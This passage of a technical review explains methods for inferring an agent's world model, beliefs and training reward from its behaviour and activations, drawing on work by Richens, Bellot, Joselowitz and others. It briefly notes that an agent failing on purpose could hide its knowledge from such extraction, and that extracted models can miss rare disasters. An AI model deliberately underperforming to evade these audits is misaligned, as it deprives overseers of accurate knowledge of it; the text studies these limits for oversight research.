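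The published algorithm subtracts half a success before dividing by the number of attempts, so it returns 2.5/10, or 0.25. This is slightly too low to fit the agent's choices, because an optimal agent would have switched at k = 2 if the probability were 0.25. The proof's general error bound uses 3/10 instead. The difference hardly matters with hundreds of attempts.

The walker by the stream revealed only the product of her belief and the hut's worth. Here, winning either bet completes the same task, so the worth of completing it cancels out and the choice depends only on probability. The bets also avoid the problem in the three-cell corridor, where the user's choices depended only on the sum of her beliefs about the two buttons. If the cart went back to the middle after every press, the observer could offer the user bets on ten presses of the left button alone. A user who thought the button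 worked 90% of the time would switch bets at 9, and one who thought it worked 50% of the time would switch at 5.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Richens and colleagues assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
- It is possible to get from any state to any other, which rules out environments where something can break for good.
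- The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice when given the same goal and history.
- On every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

They call n the depth of the goal. A bet on ten attempts has a depth of 21, made up of the first action and two subgoals for each attempt. If p is the true probability of a transition, the theorem guarantees an estimate whose error is at most

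√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.3 and an optimal agent, reducing this bound to 0.01 requires a depth of about 4,200. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the required depth is about 42,000. So even a rather unreliable agent must have learned the dynamics accurately if it can pursue long enough goals.

A less reliable agent may switch at the wrong place. With ten attempts and p = 0.3, an agent with a δ of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4. It couldn't switch at 1, because it would then choose a bet with a 14.9% chance of winning over one with an 85.1% chance, and would succeed far less than half as often as it could.

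The assumption about competence replaces the softmax rationality assumed in other methods. It is also easier to check, because the observer can count how often the agent succeeds. The best possible success rate can't exceed 100%, so an agent that completes a task 65% of the time has a δ of at most 0.35 on that task, even if the observer doesn't know the best rate. This check would rule out an agent that tries to fail, a possibility that the impossibility result left open.

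The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose a transition happens once in 2,000 attempts on average, and the observer offers bets on how often it will happen in 1,000 attempts. The chance that it never happens is 61%, so an optimal agent bets that it won't, as it would if the transition were impossible. Richens and colleagues hope that supervisors could extract models from agents that understand an environment better than the supervisors do, and use those models to check that the agents' plans are safe, but such a model could omit a rare disaster.

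*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state. Its proof also uses much simpler goals, all of "width 2", meaning that they combine two subgoals, whereas the bet on ten attempts has to cover all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

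An agent that must reach its goal on the next step needs much less knowledge. It only has to know which action is most likely to get it there. If all its actions are equally likely to succeed, any choice is optimal, whether the chance of success is 1% or 99%. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that an optimal one-step agent's policy does not constrain any single transition probability.

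Such a policy can still reveal how actions compare. If an optimal agent takes action a rather than b to reach a state, a must be at least as likely as b to lead there.

### Testing the extraction

Richens and colleagues' experiments used a simpler pair of bets, one on a run of successes and the other on a run of failures. If the chance of success, p, is 0.3, the chance of ten failures in a row is 2.8%. The chance of two successes in a row is 9% and the chance of three is 2.7%, so the agent switches to the bet on failures at three. The observer then solves an equation for p and gets an estimate of 0.28.

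The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with at most five possible results for each action in each state. Each agent learned a model of it from 500 to 10,000 random steps, then used that model to plan for whatever goal it received. Ten agents were trained for each amount of experience. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices.

The table shows the average error in the extracted probabilities. The last column is a rough calculation of the error in an agent's own model, assuming its experience was spread evenly and each action had five equally likely results.

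| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 | Agent's own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.03 |

Using longer goals reduces the extracted model's error at first, but the error soon levels off at about the size of the agent's own. The procedure therefore seems to recover the agent's model almost perfectly, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues report only how the extracted model compares with the true dynamics. Since they built the agents, they could also have compared it directly with the model each agent had learned.

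Every agent failed completely on some of the goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The extraction still worked, which suggests that good average performance is enough in practice, at least in small environments.

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world model. Their experiments don't test this, because every agent in them had an explicit model from the start. Only their theorem supports the conclusion for agents trained without one.

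### The agent's model or the true dynamics?

Suppose an agent believes that the transition probability is 0.5 when it is really 0.3. It switches bets at k = 5, so the observer estimates 0.5. When k is 4, the agent bets on more than four successes and wins 15% of the time, when the other bet would have won 85% of the time. Its δ is therefore at least 0.82, and the theorem guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.34 of the truth. The estimate is off by 0.2, which is consistent with the theorem, but the observer has recovered the agent's belief rather than the real probability.

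Richens and colleagues are mainly interested in the true dynamics, because they want to show what an agent must have learned in order to succeed. They point out that the same procedure recovers the agent's beliefs about the dynamics, with the same error bound, if the observer assumes that the agent does well according to its own model rather than in the real environment. The agent can plan imperfectly, as long as its choices would succeed often enough if its model were true.

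The two versions require different evidence. An observer can measure how often an agent succeeds in the real environment, but can't directly measure how often it would succeed under its internal model. If the agent does well in the real environment, the distinction hardly matters, because its model must be close to the truth. If it does badly, its model may be false or it may plan badly, and to tell which, the observer must again assume how the agent plans.

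Neither version shows how the agent chooses. A long table with the correct first action for every bet would pass all the tests, and the observer could extract the dynamics from it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also note that the procedure can miss knowledge the agent has. An agent that understands its environment well but plans poorly would look ignorant, and so would one that did badly on purpose.

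### Predicting an agent in a new environment

If blood pressure and health tend to change together, for example, even a perfect set of transition probabilities needn't show which affects the other. This matters when something outside the agent's control changes one of them.

Alexis Bellot and colleagues study this problem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal world model, in which each variable depends on its causes and some hidden randomness, and that it makes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume rational expectations, but only in the training environment. The agent must be "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in that environment.

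In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. The table shows how often each one works in the training environment.

| Patients | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure (40% of patients) | 50% | 100% |
| Normal blood pressure (60% of patients) | 33% | 33% |
| Everyone | 40% | 60% |

The system knows all these numbers and prefers treatment 1. Now suppose every patient starts taking a second drug that puts their blood pressure at the high level. For the 40% who already had high blood pressure, nothing changes. For the other 60%, the system may believe anything about how well the treatments will work, because no patient in the training environment had their blood pressure raised artificially.

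Treatment 1 could therefore work for between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models to show that the system could prefer either treatment. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Both models match the training data exactly, so an observer could not work out which treatment the system will choose, however much of its behaviour they saw in the training environment.

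The observer can predict the system's preference if the new situation is common enough in training. If 70% of patients already had high blood pressure and each treatment worked as well within each group as before, treatment 1 would work for at least 70% of everyone on the second drug and treatment 0 for at most 65%. The observer could then be sure that the system would prefer treatment 1.

Bellot and colleagues also work out what an observer who knows less can infer. The next table shows the smallest advantage that the system might believe each treatment has over the other. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's smallest advantage is above 0. A value of −1 means the data provide no information.

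| What the observer assumes | Advantage of treatment 1 | Advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The system is grounded, and everyone takes the second drug | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| As above, but its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| As in the first row, but its own measure of health agrees with a healthy test result only 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It is grounded, and 90% of new patients have high blood pressure for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1.00 |

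If the system knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer can never rule out any decision. Observing the system in several environments, or knowing something about which variables affect which, narrows the range of possible decisions. An observer can sometimes ease these limits by adding an action to the environment. For example, if the system could prescribe the second drug itself, the observer could offer it bets on what would happen.

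The same approach sets limits on what an observer can learn about an agent's view of fairness. Suppose a treatment works for 60% of patients in one group. The agent may believe that, if those patients had belonged to another group, the treatment would have worked for none, all or any share of them. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour never narrows this range. An observer therefore cannot conclude from behaviour that an agent believes its decisions are fair, or that it believes they are unfair.

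Harm is easier to limit. If the system gives everyone treatment 1 in the original environment, it harms the patients who would have done well only on treatment 0. The success rates of 40% and 60% imply that it must believe this group makes up between 0% and 40% of patients. (The general formula in the paper gives the same range here but seems to contain a slip, since it would put the harm at its maximum if both treatments always worked.)

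### Inferring the training reward of a language model

Language models are a special case because the dynamics are known and simple. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the text with that token added. Each action has a certain outcome, so the model can't have a false belief about where its action leads, and rational expectations are a safe assumption.

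This removes one unknown but leaves the reward and the planner unknown. Reward shaping can still move reward from one token to another, so behaviour determines at most the total reward for a whole text, up to a constant for each prompt.

Developers often fine-tune a language model with a reward while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. If this training reached its optimum, an observer with access to both versions could work out reward differences directly:

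r(x) − r(y) = β [ log(π(x)/π₀(x)) − log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ]

Here x and y are two replies to the same prompt, π₀ is the original model, π is the fine-tuned one, and β is the size of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1, and training made x twice as likely and y a tenth as likely. Then the reward for x must be higher than the reward for y by 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3. Real training stops before the optimum, so these differences are approximate.

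Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a reward from outputs instead. They fine-tuned two small language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so they could compare the recovered reward with a known one. The recovered reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that the original model computes when it reads a text. They adjusted the weights so that non-toxic texts scored higher than toxic ones, with a larger penalty when the order was wrong.

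The first test used sentences of the form "The X is Y", where the model had to supply the adjective. Before training with the reward, 151 of 500 adjectives were on the researchers' toxic list, and afterwards none were. The recovered reward identified non-toxic sentences with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, but its ranking of sentences correlated only moderately with that of the true reward (rank correlation 0.40).

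The main experiment used 2,000 comments from the Jigsaw dataset, half of them labelled toxic, with 500 kept for testing. The reported accuracy of the recovered rewards in classifying comments was 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, but the detailed test results in the appendix are weaker.

| | Toxic comments identified | Non-toxic comments identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
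| 70 million parameters | 50.0% | 99.2% | 74.6% |
| 410 million parameters | 95.2% | 74.0% | 84.6% |

Accuracy is also the wrong measure here, because the aim was to recover the reward that trained the model, and that reward is sometimes wrong too. For the larger model, the recovered reward agreed with the training reward on only 72.0% of test comments. In another 14.6% of cases, it was right where the training reward was wrong. Joselowitz and colleagues treat this as a strength, but these corrections make the recovered reward a less faithful copy of the original.

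The main experiment seems to have trained the recovered reward on the labelled Jigsaw comments, which stood in for perfect demonstrations. If so, the reward could have learned what toxic text looks like from the labels rather than from the fine-tuned model's behaviour. When the researchers used models whose toxicity had hardly changed during fine-tuning, the recovered reward for the smaller model classified every comment as non-toxic, and the one for the larger model caught only 18.4% of the toxic comments.

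The observer also needs to know what to look for. In the adjective test, the researchers paired non-toxic outputs from the fine-tuned model with toxic outputs from the earlier one. An auditor who suspected a hidden objective couldn't choose such pairs without knowing what it was. Comparing random outputs from before and after training would be a fairer test.

Joselowitz and colleagues then used the recovered rewards to fine-tune the models again. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model produced toxic text with a probability of 12.4% before any reward training, 6.7% after training with the original reward and 6.2% after training with the recovered one. This is good evidence that the recovered reward was useful. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The original reward had little effect on this model, so there was little for the recovered reward to match.

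Joselowitz and colleagues kept a version of the recovered reward from each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these versions did about equally well for the smaller model but gave quite different scores, so the method did not identify a unique reward. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers suggest that users could choose the version that suits their purpose. That makes sense for someone who wants a new reward, but it doesn't help an auditor find out which reward the model was trained on. All 60 versions come from a single training run, so they probably include only a small share of the rewards that fit.

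### What changes when a language model uses tools

The dynamics are no longer trivial when a language model can search the web, run code or send messages. After it calls a tool, the next state includes the result, which depends on the outside world. The model may predict that a search will find nothing, or that a program will work when it doesn't, and an observer who ignores these predictions will misread its choices.

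Suppose a coding agent can submit its work at once or run tests first. Testing reduces its reward by 1 and catches every bug, while submitting a bug reduces its reward by L. If the agent thinks its work has a bug with probability q, it expects skipping the tests to reduce its reward by qL on average. With softmax choice at temperature 1, an agent that skips the tests 62.2% of the time has a qL of 0.5.

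As with the walker, the agent's choices reveal only the product qL. The agent may think bugs are rare (q = 0.1) and care a lot about them (L = 5), or it may think half of its programs have bugs (q = 0.5) and care very little (L = 1). Bets like those Richens and colleagues describe could distinguish these cases. The observer could ask the agent to choose between "at most k of the next ten programs have bugs" and "more than k", with the same reward for being right either way. The observer could then infer q from the answers, because they wouldn't depend on L.

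### Checking inferences against a network's activations

An observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent plans or looks up its actions in a table, but one who can see inside the agent may be able to. Researchers look for world models in a network's activations, which are the numbers its units compute, much as neuroscientists look for beliefs in neural recordings from animals. In the usual procedure, as Richens and colleagues describe it, researchers train a simple program called a "probe" to read some feature of the environment, such as the position of pieces on a game board, from the activations. They then change the activations that represent that feature and check whether the agent acts as if the environment had changed.

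Richens and colleagues cite *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (Bush and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that agents trained without an explicit world model may still learn to plan. Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, illustrates how an observer could test for such planning. Suppose the observer infers from a network's moves that it plans to push a box right and then up. If a probe can read those two pushes from the network's activations before the first move, the inference has some support. A stronger test is to change the activations so that the probe reads "left" instead of "right". If the network then pushes the box left and adjusts its later moves to suit, it was using the plan. If its moves stay the same, the probe found information that the network doesn't use.

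A powerful probe may compute a feature itself, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or both. Most probes also detect the present state of the environment rather than its dynamics, and researchers may have to retrain them whenever the agent or environment changes. Richens and colleagues add that requiring an agent to respond sensibly when researchers change its activations comes close to assuming that it has a causal world model. The reasoning would be circular if researchers kept only the features that gave the expected response, but this is less of a problem when they predict the response in advance and report the failures.

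Researchers could use each approach to check the other. Suppose an agent's choices among an observer's bets suggest that it believes a transition has a probability of 0.3. If researchers find where the network represents this number and change it to 0.6, the agent should switch bets at 6 instead of 3. It should also change its route to any goal where that transition matters. An agent that stored a separate answer for every bet would have no single number to change.

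*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that observes a 15-by-15 grid and tries to infer an agent's representation of the grid, its transition model and its Q-values. The system is not told which moving object is an agent or what actions it takes. It starts from the network of another agent that had learned to collect food, and is penalised for departing far from that network. It then has to explain the behaviour of an agent heading for the lower-left edge, while a decoy moves at random.

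After 35 rounds, the system imitating the edge-seeking agent collected far more reward than a random walk and nearly as much as the agent itself. But Kuhn and colleagues measured only reward and did not compare the transition model the system inferred with the agent's own. Both agents had learned to move around the same grid, so the starting network's transition model was probably close to correct before the system had observed anything. A better test would use an agent with a false belief, such as one that had learned in a grid where two of the moves were swapped.
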